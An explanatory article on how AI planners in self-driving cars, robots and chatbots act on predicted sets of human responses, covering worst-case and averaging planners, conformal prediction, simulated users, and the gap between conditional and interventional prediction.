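# Risks when AI planners act on predicted sets of human responses

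## What planning against a set of human responses means

Many AI systems have to act before they can observe how a person will react. For example, a self-driving car may pull out of a side road before the driver on the main road has shown whether she will slow down. The planner is the part of such a system that chooses an action by comparing the predicted consequences of each option, which depend on what the person does next (the human response). Some planners predict a single response, and some assign probabilities to different responses. Others use a prediction set, the collection of responses that the planner treats as possible, and look for an action with an acceptable outcome for every response in the set. Planning with sets developed in robotics and control engineering. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) proposed extending it to chatbots by treating a conversation as a safety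 game against an imagined worst-case user.

### Three ways to plan

The simplest planner relies on a single predicted response. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, describes a common version, which assumes that every moving obstacle will keep its present velocity and rules out any robot velocity that would then end in a collision. This takes little computation, and the assumption is often right over a second or so, but the plan makes no allowance for it being wrong.

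A planner can also weight each response by its probability and choose the action with the best average result. *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (Schmerling, Leung and colleagues, 2017) describes a driving planner that works this way. It plans 1.5 seconds ahead, in five windows of 0.3 seconds. In each window the car can take one of eight actions, which combine four accelerations with a move toward the left or the right lane. The previous round of planning has already settled the first window, which leaves 8⁴ = 4,096 sequences to compare. The planner simulates nearly 100,000 human responses in about a quarter of a second on one graphics card, then starts on the sequence with the lowest expected cost.

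Worst-case planning, also called max-min planning, uses no probabilities at the moment of choice. Write *A* for the actions open to the planner, *C* for the prediction set, and *u*(*a*, *h*) for the payoff when the planner takes action *a* and the person responds with *h*. The rule is

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; \min_{h \in C} \; u(a,h)$$

For each action, the planner finds the response in the set that would give the worst payoff. It then takes the action whose worst payoff is highest.

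LaValle (2020), in the textbook section *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, gives the same rule with costs instead of payoffs, which swaps "max" and "min". He asks the reader to imagine an opponent who already knows the robot's move and picks the most damaging reply. This opponent is only a device for doing the calculation, and using it doesn't require believing that the other driver is hostile.

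### A car at a junction

For example, a car may need to turn out of a side road while another car approaches on the main road. The turning car can wait, creep forward or go. The other car's driver can yield, continue at the same speed or accelerate. The payoffs are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| Car's action | Driver yields | Driver continues | Driver accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
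| Creep | 4 | 1 | −20 |
| Go | 10 | −100 | −100 |

Waiting gains nothing but carries no risk. Creeping forward gains a little even if the other driver continues, but ends badly if she speeds up. Going gains the most if she yields and is disastrous otherwise.

What the car does under the worst-case rule depends on which responses are in the set:

| Prediction set | Worst payoff of waiting | Worst payoff of creeping | Worst payoff of going | Choice |
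|---|---|---|---|---|
| {yield} | 0 | 4 | 10 | Go |
| {yield, continue} | 0 | 1 | −100 | Creep |
| {yield, continue, accelerate} | 0 | −20 | −100 | Wait |

The payoffs, the road and the other driver are the same in every row. Only the set grows, and the car's behavior changes from bold to timid. There is a simple mathematical reason for this. Adding a response to the set can lower an action's worst payoff or leave it alone, but can never raise it. Larger sets therefore favor actions whose results hardly depend on the person, and at a junction that means staying put. (Strictly, it matters which responses are in the set as well as how many. The set {yield, accelerate} has two members, like the set that made the car creep, and with it the car waits.)

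The three ways to plan can also lead to different actions from the same forecast. Suppose the car's model assigns a 70% chance to yielding, 28% to continuing and 2% to accelerating. A planner that commits to the most likely response goes. A planner that averages over the responses creeps, because creeping is worth 0.70 × 4 + 0.28 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 2.68 on average, compared with 0 for waiting and −23 for going. A worst-case planner whose set includes all three responses waits.

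Which of them is right depends on what the designer wants. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, considered a decision-maker who has only a prediction set and knows its coverage, which is how often the person's actual response falls inside the set. (Conformal prediction, a method that sizes a set from past prediction errors, can bring coverage to a chosen level.) They proved that worst-case planning is the best policy if this decision-maker wants the highest payoff that can be counted on with a given probability, say 95%. A decision-maker who wants the best average payoff needs calibrated probabilities, which means that events forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. The best policy is then to act as if the forecast were true.

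The 95% goal doesn't account for how bad the outcomes in the other 5% could be. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, asked what a planner should do if it has only a set but its designer cares about the average payoff. Let α be the largest chance that the response falls outside the set. An action's lowest average payoff consistent with the set is its worst payoff inside the set, minus α times the further drop to its worst payoff outside (if there is a further drop). With the set {yield, continue}, creeping has a worst payoff of 1 inside and −20 outside, so its lowest average payoff is 1 − 21α. Waiting is worth 0, so creeping is better only if α is below 1/21, or about 4.8%. At exactly 95% coverage, waiting is slightly better. Under the plain worst-case rule, the car creeps whatever α is, because acceleration, the response with the −20 payoff, is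 outside the set and the rule ignores it.

### Why engineers use sets at all

Planning against a set of human responses ignores how probable each response is, so it uses less information than averaging does. The reason to ignore the probabilities is that the rare responses can be the dangerous ones, and their probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

Suppose that in the junction example the penalty for creeping into an accelerating driver were 2,000 instead of 20, and the chance of yielding stayed at 70%. Creeping would then be better than waiting, on average, only if the chance of acceleration were below about 1 in 650. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the car should creep, and if it is 1 in 500, the car should wait. An engineer with records of a thousand similar encounters would expect one acceleration in the first case and two in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the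 cases apart with any confidence.

When the distribution of responses is unknown, engineers usually assume a shape for it. In the section *Incorrect assumptions on conditional distributions*, LaValle warns that fitting a bell curve will always produce some best fit, even when the true distribution has a larger tail or several peaks. Rare responses, such as the driver accelerating, are in the tail.

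*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which this kind of error causes a collision. The robot modeled a person as walking toward one of two goals, with equal probability. The person instead walked straight ahead, toward a spot midway between them that was not in the model. The predictor that used the full probabilities gave the straight path too little weight, and the robot hit the person. A second predictor used the probabilities only to discard actions that were too unlikely, and treated the rest as equally possible. Walking straight ahead was among the remaining actions, so the robot steered around the person. The team confirmed the pattern with a small wheeled robot and a human participant. Bansal and colleagues note that guarding against every position the person could physically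 reach would also have been safe, but would have made the robot less efficient.

This is a single scenario, designed to expose the weakness. The successful set also came from the same flawed model, with a cutoff applied. It worked because the model, although wrong about the goals, still assigned higher probabilities to likely steps than to unlikely ones. So a planner that uses a set can work with a less accurate probability model, but the model still needs some accuracy.

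Worst-case planning also makes implicit assumptions about likelihood. In *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, LaValle gives the example of a friend who offers either 1 euro in cash or a check for 1,000 euros that has a small chance of bouncing. A worst-case planner takes the euro, however rich and reliable the friend is. He adds that for virtually any worst-case decision, one can find probabilities that would lead an averaging planner to the same choice. At the junction, with the original payoffs and yielding still at 70%, a car that waits acts like an averaging planner that puts the chance of acceleration at 15% or more. A designer who puts "accelerate" in the set may not have intended any such estimate.

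Derajić describes a similar tradeoff. Accurate predictions allow efficient motion, but behavior outside the model can invalidate the safety constraints. Planning against the worst case within assumed bounds doesn't need accurate predictions as long as the bounds hold, but it makes the planner more cautious. How much caution is acceptable is partly a question for society. In *From Gambits to Assurances*, Hu (2025) asks whether it is enough for a car to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, and how to judge that figure if the car can only achieve it by always stopping until the person has moved.

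### What people are predicted to do and what they can do

The driver on the main road can yield, continue or accelerate. These three actions form her option set, which is the set of actions a person can take with acceptable consequences. If the planner uses the prediction set {yield}, her option set still includes continuing and accelerating. A cautious model may also predict actions outside her option set, such as accelerating when a truck just ahead of her makes that impossible.

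Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish between all the actions a human could take and those the AI system accounts for, and they let the designer decide which actions to leave out. The most conservative choice is to leave out none. A less conservative designer might exclude reckless behavior, such as knowingly doing something harmful.

IEEE (2022) developed standard 2846 on what an automated vehicle should assume about other road users. It covers behavior that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A pedestrian on the sidewalk could jump sideways into the road at any moment, but human drivers do not normally plan for it. In the studies that IEEE collected, people on crosswalks averaged between 1.5 and 1.9 meters per second, while the highest running speed listed for a jaywalker was 12.4 meters per second, roughly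 what an elite sprinter reaches. A planner that allowed for the higher figure would have to assume that anyone near the curb might run into the road at that speed. At junctions IEEE allows for more, noting that other road users may violate the right of way or give it up.

IEEE's working group has since completed an amendment to the 2022 standard and a guide to applying it. The standard sets a minimum list of assumptions and excludes prediction and perception errors from its scope. It does not guarantee that a vehicle that follows it is safe.

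A prediction set can shrink because the planner has learned more about what a person will do, or because the planner's own action has limited what she can reasonably do. Suppose the other driver brakes and flashes her lights. The planner now has grounds to drop "continue" and "accelerate" from its set, though she can still do everything she could before. If the car instead noses so far into her lane that she would hit it by carrying on, "continue" also leaves the set, but only because the car has made it too dangerous for her. LaValle gives a version of the rule for this second case, in which the set of possible responses depends on the robot's own action. Neither version of the formula accounts for why the set is small, so if both cases produce the same set and the same payoffs, the planner scores them equally.

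The same structure appears where there is no risk of a physical collision. A shopping assistant, a chatbot on a store's website, might predict whether a customer will accept a suggestion, ask a question or leave. If its prediction set is {accept}, the best move may be to open the payment page at once. If the set is {accept, ask}, it does better to suggest a product and explain the choice. If the set also includes leaving, it may find out what the customer needs before suggesting anything. Bajcsy and Fisac count typed prompts, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and online purchases as human actions of this kind. The customer's option set is wider than the three predicted responses, since she can also compare prices elsewhere or come back tomorrow. Here too, the store can remove "leave" from the prediction set either by offering something she wants or by making the exit hard to find.

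## How prediction sets of human behavior are built

The junction example took the prediction set as given. In practice a designer has to build one, and there are four main ways to do it.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bounds | Current position, top speed, time | Every place the person could reach | The person stays within the bounds |
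| Behavior model with a confidence term | Likely goals, recent movements, a probability cutoff | The places that sufficiently likely actions lead to | The model can tell likely actions from unlikely ones, or its errors show early enough |
| Conformal prediction | Any predictor and a list of its past errors | A region around the prediction, with a chosen coverage | New cases come from the same process as the past ones |
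| Simulated user | The conversation so far and the user's goal | A list of possible replies | The simulated replies are as varied as real ones |

### Physical bounds

Suppose a robot assumes that a pedestrian can move at up to 2 meters per second in any direction. After 3 seconds she can be anywhere in a disc with a radius of 6 meters, which control engineers call her forward reachable set. The disc grows with time, and the robot compares each moment of its plan with the disc for that moment. It can cross a spot 5 meters from her starting position if it is gone within 2.5 seconds, minus a margin for the width of the person and the robot.

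The disc's area grows with the square of the time, from about 13 square meters after one second to 113 after three. Cars have narrower sets for their speed because they can't move sideways. A car traveling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s² will be between 6 and 44 meters farther along the road after three seconds. For more complicated movements, engineers calculate the set numerically, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the motion.

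This method requires a judgment about the right top speed to assume for the pedestrian, though not a theory of what the pedestrian wants. At 12.4 meters per second, the speed of the fastest jaywalker in IEEE's data, the radius after 3 seconds would be 37 meters. At 1.5 meters per second, it would be 4.5 meters, and someone who broke into a jog would leave the set.

Even moderate bounds can produce a prediction set that fills all the available space. *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes a laboratory test with one pedestrian in which a robot that avoided the full reachable set had to leave the test area.

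### Behavior models with a confidence term

Bajcsy and colleagues shrank the set by discarding unlikely actions and treating the rest as equally possible. The same method kept the robot from hitting the pedestrian in the earlier two-goal example. The model assumed that the pedestrian walked at about 0.6 meters per second. For each goal, her possible headings followed a bell curve centered on the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The robot also kept a belief, meaning a probability for each goal, and updated it as she walked.

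To build the set, the robot combines the two curves according to its belief and keeps the headings whose probability density is at least a cutoff δ:

$$U = \Big\{\, u : \sum_{g} b(g)\, p(u \mid x, g) \ge \delta \Big\}$$

Here *u* is a heading, *x* is the person's position, *g* is a goal and *b*(*g*) is the robot's belief that *g* is the person's goal. If the robot is certain of the goal, a cutoff of 0.02 per radian keeps every heading within about 114 degrees of the direction to the goal, and a cutoff of 0.2 keeps only those within about 61 degrees.

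The robot has to repeat this calculation for each later moment, updating its belief about the pedestrian's goal along with the predicted position. Using its current belief every time would mean assuming that the pedestrian chooses a goal again at every step. After an imagined step toward the left-hand goal, the belief in that goal rises, and some steps toward the right-hand goal may fall below the cutoff.

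In simulations, these sets took up about 45% of the full reachable set and were about twice as large as those of a predictor that relied on the exact probabilities. But they still contained the person's actual path as the simulated walking ranged from perfectly direct to random. They also stayed more accurate than the exact-probability predictor when the person had a goal, or was avoiding an obstacle, that was missing from the model.

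In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal and colleagues state that such a model must be accurate enough that every action likely for the real person passes the cutoff. They also calculate how long a robot needs to correct a mistaken belief. In their example, the robot starts 90% sure that a person is wandering at random, when she is walking straight ahead. It needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of this, depending on how clearly her steps reveal it.

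The model may also fit the person badly whatever goal she has. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed to detect this from how rational her actions look under the model. A common formula makes the probability of an action proportional to

$$e^{\beta Q(u)}$$

where *Q*(*u*) is how well the action serves the person's supposed goal and β is the robot's confidence in the model. As an illustration, let walking straight to the goal score 0, a slight turn −0.2 and a sharp turn −1. With β = 10 the three probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.004%. With β = 0.05 they are about a third each. A cutoff of 1% removes the sharp turn in the first case and nothing in the second.

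The robot estimates β from the person's recent movements. If she swerves around a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about, β drops and the set widens. The team tested this with 48 recorded walks by 16 people and a simulated drone that had to fly past them. When there was a spill, a drone that kept updating β almost always stayed at a safe distance, while drones with β fixed at 10 or 0.05 came closer.

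These pedestrian models leave out people's reactions to the robot. Drivers do react, for example by slowing down to let a merging car in. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore models the other driver as a player in a game. She either leads, choosing her path and expecting the robot car to adapt, or follows, adapting to the robot car's path. The robot car estimates her role and β together. It then takes a list of paths she might drive, discards those with a probability of 0.001 or less, and finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering among the rest.

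Those extremes replace the physical limits in a worst-case calculation. The calculation finds every situation in which the other driver, staying within the limits, could cause a collision whatever the robot car did. These situations make up a danger zone, and when the car reaches its edge, a safety filter takes over from the planner. Narrower limits make the zone smaller, so the filter takes over less often.

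Tian and colleagues ran 20 simulated roundabout merges with each type of driver. With a driver who fit the model, the filter was active 4.7% of the time, compared with 23.3% under the full physical limits. With a distracted driver who held her controls constant, it was active 41.7% of the time, compared with 42.1%, so the prediction set had widened to nearly the full physical limits. The car had no collisions in either case. When the team removed the confidence term and kept the game model, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs.

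When confidence is zero, every path on the list is equally likely, and the set returns to the full limits only if the cutoff is low enough to keep them all. With 500 paths, each has a probability of 0.002, so a cutoff of 0.001 keeps every path. With 2,000 paths, each has a probability of 0.0005, so the same cutoff would discard them all just when the set should be widest.

In addition, the confidence term β falls only after the car has observed something surprising. A driver who has matched the model for ten seconds and then swerves may therefore already be outside the set when the swerve begins.

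The designer also can't tell from the cutoff how often the person's actual response will be inside the set. Setting δ to 0.02 doesn't mean the set will contain the response 98% of the time. In *Predicting Stochastic Human Forward Reachable Sets Based on Learned Human Behavior*, Shih (2019) came closer to providing this information by learning nested sets from eight people steering a simulated vehicle. Each set had its own probability of containing the path, from 75% to 100%. Conformal prediction also starts from recorded behavior, and it comes with a proof about coverage.

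### Conformal prediction

The basic version, called split conformal prediction, works as follows for a 90% target:

1. Take any predictor, such as one that estimates where a pedestrian will be in one second.
2. Run it on 99 past cases that played no part in training it, and record the distance between each prediction and the pedestrian's actual position.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.8 meters.
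4. For a new pedestrian, draw a circle with a radius of 0.8 meters around the predicted position. The inside of the circle is the prediction set.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains why this works. If the new case comes from the same process as the 99 old ones, its error, which is not yet known, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The coverage is 90% however good the predictor is, but a poor predictor has large errors and so gets a large circle.

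For *n* past errors and an accepted miss rate of α, the radius is the *k*-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 9 past errors and a 95% target, *k* is 9.5 rounded up, or 10. There is no tenth error. The largest of the nine guarantees only 90%, so the only set that is certain to meet the target is infinite. A finite set needs at least 19 past errors for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. A designer with too few cases can at least cut the infinite set back to the physical disc, which loses no coverage as long as the speed limit holds.

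The 90% is also an average over all the samples of 99 cases that the designer might have collected, so the coverage from any one sample can be higher or lower. If the cases are independent, that coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 87% would not be unusual.

Planners usually need to predict a whole path rather than one position. If a robot draws a 90% circle for each of five future moments, the chance that the pedestrian stays inside all five can be as low as 50%. The designer can use 98% circles instead, which guarantees at least 90% overall but requires at least 49 past cases. Alternatively, the designer can record the largest error along each past path and apply the four steps to those errors.

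#### When new cases differ from old ones

The argument about places in line assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases come from the same process as the past cases used to size the set. More exactly, every ordering of the 100 cases must have been equally likely. Errors collected on weekday mornings may not be exchangeable with errors on a Saturday night. Ninety-nine video frames of one pedestrian do not count as 99 separate cases, because a person who is hard to predict in one frame is probably hard to predict in the next. Exchangeability can also fail when the robot's plan changes how people move.

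Gibbs and Candès dealt with changing conditions by adjusting the set after every prediction. Let α be the target miss rate and α<sub>*t*</sub> the miss rate that the method uses at time *t* to choose the radius. Let err<sub>*t*</sub> be 1 if the person's response fell outside the set and 0 if it fell inside. The update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers α<sub>*t*</sub> by 0.0045, which tends to widen the next set, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α<sub>*t*</sub> can hold steady only if about one response in ten falls outside its set.

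"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" proves that the average miss rate approaches the target for any data, even if they aren't exchangeable. If α<sub>*t*</sub> drops below zero, the set becomes infinite and can't miss, which pushes α<sub>*t*</sub> back up. This keeps α<sub>*t*</sub> from drifting far, which forces the misses to balance out over time. In tests on stock prices, the method kept its coverage close to 90% over two-year windows, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a version with a fixed α failed. This is only indirect evidence about people, because stock prices don't react to a robot's movements.

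The guarantee covers only the long-run average. With the settings above, the gap between the actual and target miss rates after *T* predictions is at most 181/*T*. After 1,000 predictions, that still allows a miss rate of up to 28%, and it takes 18,100 predictions to bring the gap down to one percentage point. A method could also satisfy the guarantee by repeatedly using an infinite set nine times and an empty set the tenth. The correction also comes only after a miss, which in driving, unlike in trading, may be a collision.

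### Replies from a simulated user

A chatbot's designer can predict a customer's next message by asking a language model to play the customer. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) describe the usual arrangement in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. The simulator receives a description of what the user wants and the conversation so far, then writes the user's next message. Running it 20 times on the same conversation gives 20 possible replies, which can serve as the prediction set.

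If the simulator gives a certain reply 2% of the time, 20 samples have a 67% chance of missing it, and 100 samples have a 13% chance. More samples won't capture replies that real customers give but the simulator never does. Customers may also respond by closing the page without writing anything, so the simulator needs a special signal for ending the conversation, like the one Mehri and colleagues provided.

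Mehri and colleagues tested how closely 24 simulators match the variety of real users' behavior, using 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, for example how they made requests and reacted to answers. They sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and measured the distance between the distributions of real and simulated users across those clusters, with zero meaning identical. For coding, the distance was 0.028 between two groups of real users and 0.246 between real users and the closest simulator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For writing, the distance between two groups of real users was 0.020, and no simulator got below 0.411.

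Some of this gap may come from the setup. The simulated users talked to Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, while the real ones had talked to older versions of ChatGPT, and people may behave differently with a different assistant. But the setup doesn't seem to explain all of the missing behaviors. In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced users who were terse, businesslike or commanding. It added friendliness, thanks and formal pleasantries that real users seldom offered.

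For a worst-case planner, the missing behaviors are a more serious problem than the invented ones, because it ignores any reply outside its set.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same excess of politeness in customer service. They asked 451 people to play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks and gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. Of the people's messages, 29% were short and 15.3% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% for the simulator GPT-4o. Simulators also gave more details up front and complained less when something went wrong. On a 0-to-100 index of overall similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

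The difference affected how often the customer service agent completed its tasks, which was 63.6% of the time with human customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because the human participants were also playing a role and had no real flights at stake.

The simplest remedy designers have tried is to tell the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues wrote such a prompt, based on their own findings, and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behavior, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

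Another method is to mix simulators. Mehri and colleagues found that drawing simulated users at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the distance for coding from 0.246 to 0.226. The gain is small because many simulators behave alike, especially those from the same model family. If five models all play a polite customer, using all five adds little to a prediction set.

A third remedy is to train a model to play users. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that their trained model, UserLM-8b, varied its wording and pace more than prompted GPT models, which tended to stick to the script. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, had 111 people write responses to Reddit posts and compare them with simulated ones. Participants said the trained model matched their stance and tone more often than the alternatives did.

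These results have not carried over well to other settings. In the customer service tasks, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the similarity index and a version of HumanLM scored 46.9, both below most of the general-purpose models. UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these small models have trouble following instructions for a complicated role. In the coding conversations, however, the same version of HumanLM was about as close to real users as Gemini 3.1 Pro. UserLM-8b came closest of all on writing, although its training data overlapped with the test conversations. A designer can't assume that a simulator that works for one kind of conversation will work for another.

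All of these studies compare simulated users with real ones as groups, or judge single replies. A planner also needs a measure of how often a real customer's next reply is close to one of the sampled replies. The designer could use conformal prediction for this, by taking 99 real conversations, sampling 20 simulated replies for each, and measuring how far the real reply was in meaning from the nearest sample. To reach 90% coverage, the set would have to include every reply within the 90th smallest of those distances from any sample. If the simulator's replies are too uniform, that distance will be large, and the set will include many replies that have little in common with any of the samples.

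### Average coverage and group coverage

Coverage of 90% means that the sets contain people's actual behavior in 90% of all cases combined, so coverage can be much lower for a small group. Suppose 5% of the people a robot meets use wheelchairs, and its sets contain their actual movements only half the time. If the sets work 92.1% of the time for everyone else, total coverage is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 92.1%, or about 90%, and the robot still meets its target. The adaptive method has the same problem because its update treats all misses the same.

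The obvious solution is to size a separate set for each group. The robot must then recognize the group before it makes the prediction, and the designer needs enough data from each group. Among 99 past cases, about five would involve wheelchair users, but a finite set with 90% coverage needs at least nine cases from the group. The designer would have to collect around 180 cases in total to expect nine involving wheelchair users, and the radius would then be the largest of those nine errors.

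A chatbot's designer may not know which groups to look for. Terse customers could be one such group, because the simulators rarely imitate them. A prediction set calibrated on all customers together could reach 90% coverage mostly from the polite ones.

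## Sets that are too narrow and plans that are too bold

A prediction set is too narrow if it leaves out something that people do. On February 14, 2016, a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing in Silicon Valley pulled out to get around some sandbags and hit the side of a city bus, which the car had predicted would yield. The car was moving at 2 mph and the bus at 15, and nobody was hurt. CBS News' *DMV* summarizes the crash report that Google filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

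At the junction, a car with the prediction set {yield} goes ahead, and Google's car did much the same before its crash with a bus. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reported that the car's human test driver also believed the bus would slow or stop. After the crash, Google changed its software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield, which corrected the prediction only for that type of vehicle. To correct such errors before a crash, a designer has to know how a prediction set comes to omit a response as ordinary as driving on.

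### Conditional and interventional prediction

One way to lose such a response is to learn from traffic records without asking why the recorded drivers acted as they did.

A predictor that ignores the planner's own plan has to allow for everything the planner's car might do, which leads to hesitant driving. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) therefore built a model that predicts what another agent will do if the planner takes a given action. They trained it on 19 million recorded driving scenes. In 95% of the training samples, the model received the path that one car went on to drive and learned to predict the paths of the cars around it. A planner can then replace the recorded path with its own plan.

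This is conditional prediction, which describes what people did in recorded cases where the other party happened to act in a given way. A planner needs interventional prediction, which describes what people will do if the system imposes that action on them. The two differ because the recorded drivers didn't act at random. Many of those who went first did so because someone had already let them through.

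Suppose a designer has records of 1,000 encounters at the junction. In 300 of them the driver on the main road slows early, and in 700 she keeps her speed. Side-road drivers usually pull out when she slows early and almost never when she keeps her speed. Suppose also that when a car does pull out in front of a driver who has kept her speed, she brakes soon enough to let it through in half the cases.

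| What she does at first | Recorded encounters | Side-road driver went | She let that driver through | She would let through a car that always goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 300 | 270 | 270 | 300 |
| Keeps her speed | 700 | 14 | 7 | 350 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 277 (97.5%) | 650 (65%) |

The conditional prediction is that she yields 97.5% of the time. This describes the records correctly, but if the car relied on it and pulled out every time, she would yield only 65% of the time. If the planner discards responses with a probability below 5%, it drops "continue" from the set and the car goes. Averaging over the responses instead doesn't help, because with the payoffs from the junction example, going appears to be worth about 7 but is really worth −28.5.

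The bias is larger when the recorded drivers are more cautious. If none of them had ever pulled out in front of someone who was keeping her speed, the conditional prediction would be 100%, and the records would contain no evidence about what happens when a car does this.

In symbols, let *h*<sub>*t*</sub> be the position and speed of the human's car at step *t*, and *r*<sub>*t*</sub> those of the robot's. The conditional prediction gives each possible human path a probability proportional to

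$$\prod_{t} p(h_t \mid h_{t-1}, r_{t-1}) \; p(r_t \mid r_{t-1}, h_{t-1})$$

The first factor is how the human reacts to what the robot has done so far. The second is how likely a recorded driver in the robot's place would have been to make the robot's next move, given what the human was doing. Drivers tend to go when others yield, so if the robot's plan is to go, this factor raises the probability of the paths on which the human yields. But a robot that follows a fixed plan makes its next move whatever the human does. The interventional prediction therefore leaves the second factor out:

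$$p(h_{1:T} \mid do(r_{1:T})) = \prod_{t} p(h_t \mid h_{t-1}, r_{t-1})$$

The word "do", which comes from the theory of causality, marks an action that someone imposes instead of merely observing it.

### A simulated crossing

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) compared the two predictions in a simulation of two cars heading for the same point. Both start 15 meters from that point, the human at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s. The human follows a standard formula from traffic research, with random variation in her acceleration. The car that would reach the point sooner at its current speed has priority, and the other aims to stop there. At the start the human is 1.9 seconds away and the robot 3 seconds, so the robot would normally yield.

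Instead the robot accelerates at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s. It gets to the crossing point after 1.75 seconds, about a tenth of a second before the human would if she kept her initial speed. Ignoring the random variation, the priority rule gives the robot priority only after almost a second. By then the human has covered about half the distance to the crossing point and would have to brake hard to stop in time.

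Tang and colleagues describe conditional prediction as a forecast of what a driver would do if she knew the robot's plan in advance. Over 10,000 trials, it predicted that the human would always yield and the cars would never collide. In effect, the robot's burst of speed counted as evidence that the human had already begun to slow down. When the robot carried out the plan, the human sometimes didn't yield, and there were collisions. Even when she did yield, she began braking much later than predicted.

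The paper presents its results as histograms and doesn't give a collision rate. Its opening diagram shows a driver at a roundabout yielding with probability 1.0 under conditional prediction and 0.7 under interventional prediction, but those numbers only illustrate the idea. The simulation uses one set of starting conditions and a formula in place of a person. It shows that the error can make a dangerous plan look perfectly safe, but it doesn't show how often this happens on real roads.

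### Why accuracy scores favor the wrong model

Developers usually compare predictors by how closely they match recorded traffic. In those records, a human drove the car that stands in for the robot and reacted to everyone else. The car's later movements therefore contain information about what the others did earlier, and a conditional model can use it to lower its error. A model that correctly ignored this information would look less accurate. No recording shows what the other drivers would have done if the car had followed a different plan.

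Tolstaya and colleagues reported that giving their model the other car's future path cut its average error by about 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14, and took this as confirmation that the model was using the information. Some of this gain may be legitimate, since drivers do brake when someone cuts in ahead of them, but some may come from hints, and the average error doesn't show how much comes from each.

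Tang and colleagues proposed a test for whether a prediction model wrongly uses later parts of a robot's plan to predict people's earlier behavior. If a robot imposes a six-second plan, nothing it does after the first two seconds can affect how people behave during those two seconds. The researchers divided the recorded future path of the robot's car into three two-second parts and calculated how much each part helped a model predict the other cars' first two seconds. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A part's Shapley value is the average gain in accuracy from supplying it, taken over every combination of the other parts. When a part was missing, they filled the gap with plausible paths from a second model.

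They applied the test to Trajectron++, a well-known prediction model, on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving. Trajectron++ can receive the robot's future step by step as the prediction proceeds, which causes no problem. It also receives a summary of the whole six seconds before it makes any prediction. Tang and colleagues tested the model with this summary and then with the summary blocked. The table gives each part's contribution to predicting where the other car is after two seconds:

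| Part of the robot's path | With the summary | Summary blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| 4 to 6 seconds | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |

With the summary, about 40% of the benefit came from parts of the path that the other driver could not yet have seen. On the two other accuracy measures, the shares were 39% and 37%.

Each of the later parts improved the predicted position by only about a centimeter on average, with large variation between cases. But most recorded traffic involves little interaction, so the average is a poor measure of the few moments when two drivers are negotiating who goes first. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to matter mainly in those moments. They didn't connect the model to a planner, so they couldn't measure how many bad plans the bias would cause.

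The comparison also qualifies the paper's own claim that a conditional model will always score better. Judged by the probability assigned to the recorded path, the version with the summary scored 13.4% better than a model that ignored the robot's future, while the blocked version scored 4.8% better. On the two distance measures, the blocked version did as well as the version with the summary or slightly better. Ranking the models by probability would therefore have favored the version with the summary, which was the faulty one, and ranking them by distance would have shown little difference.

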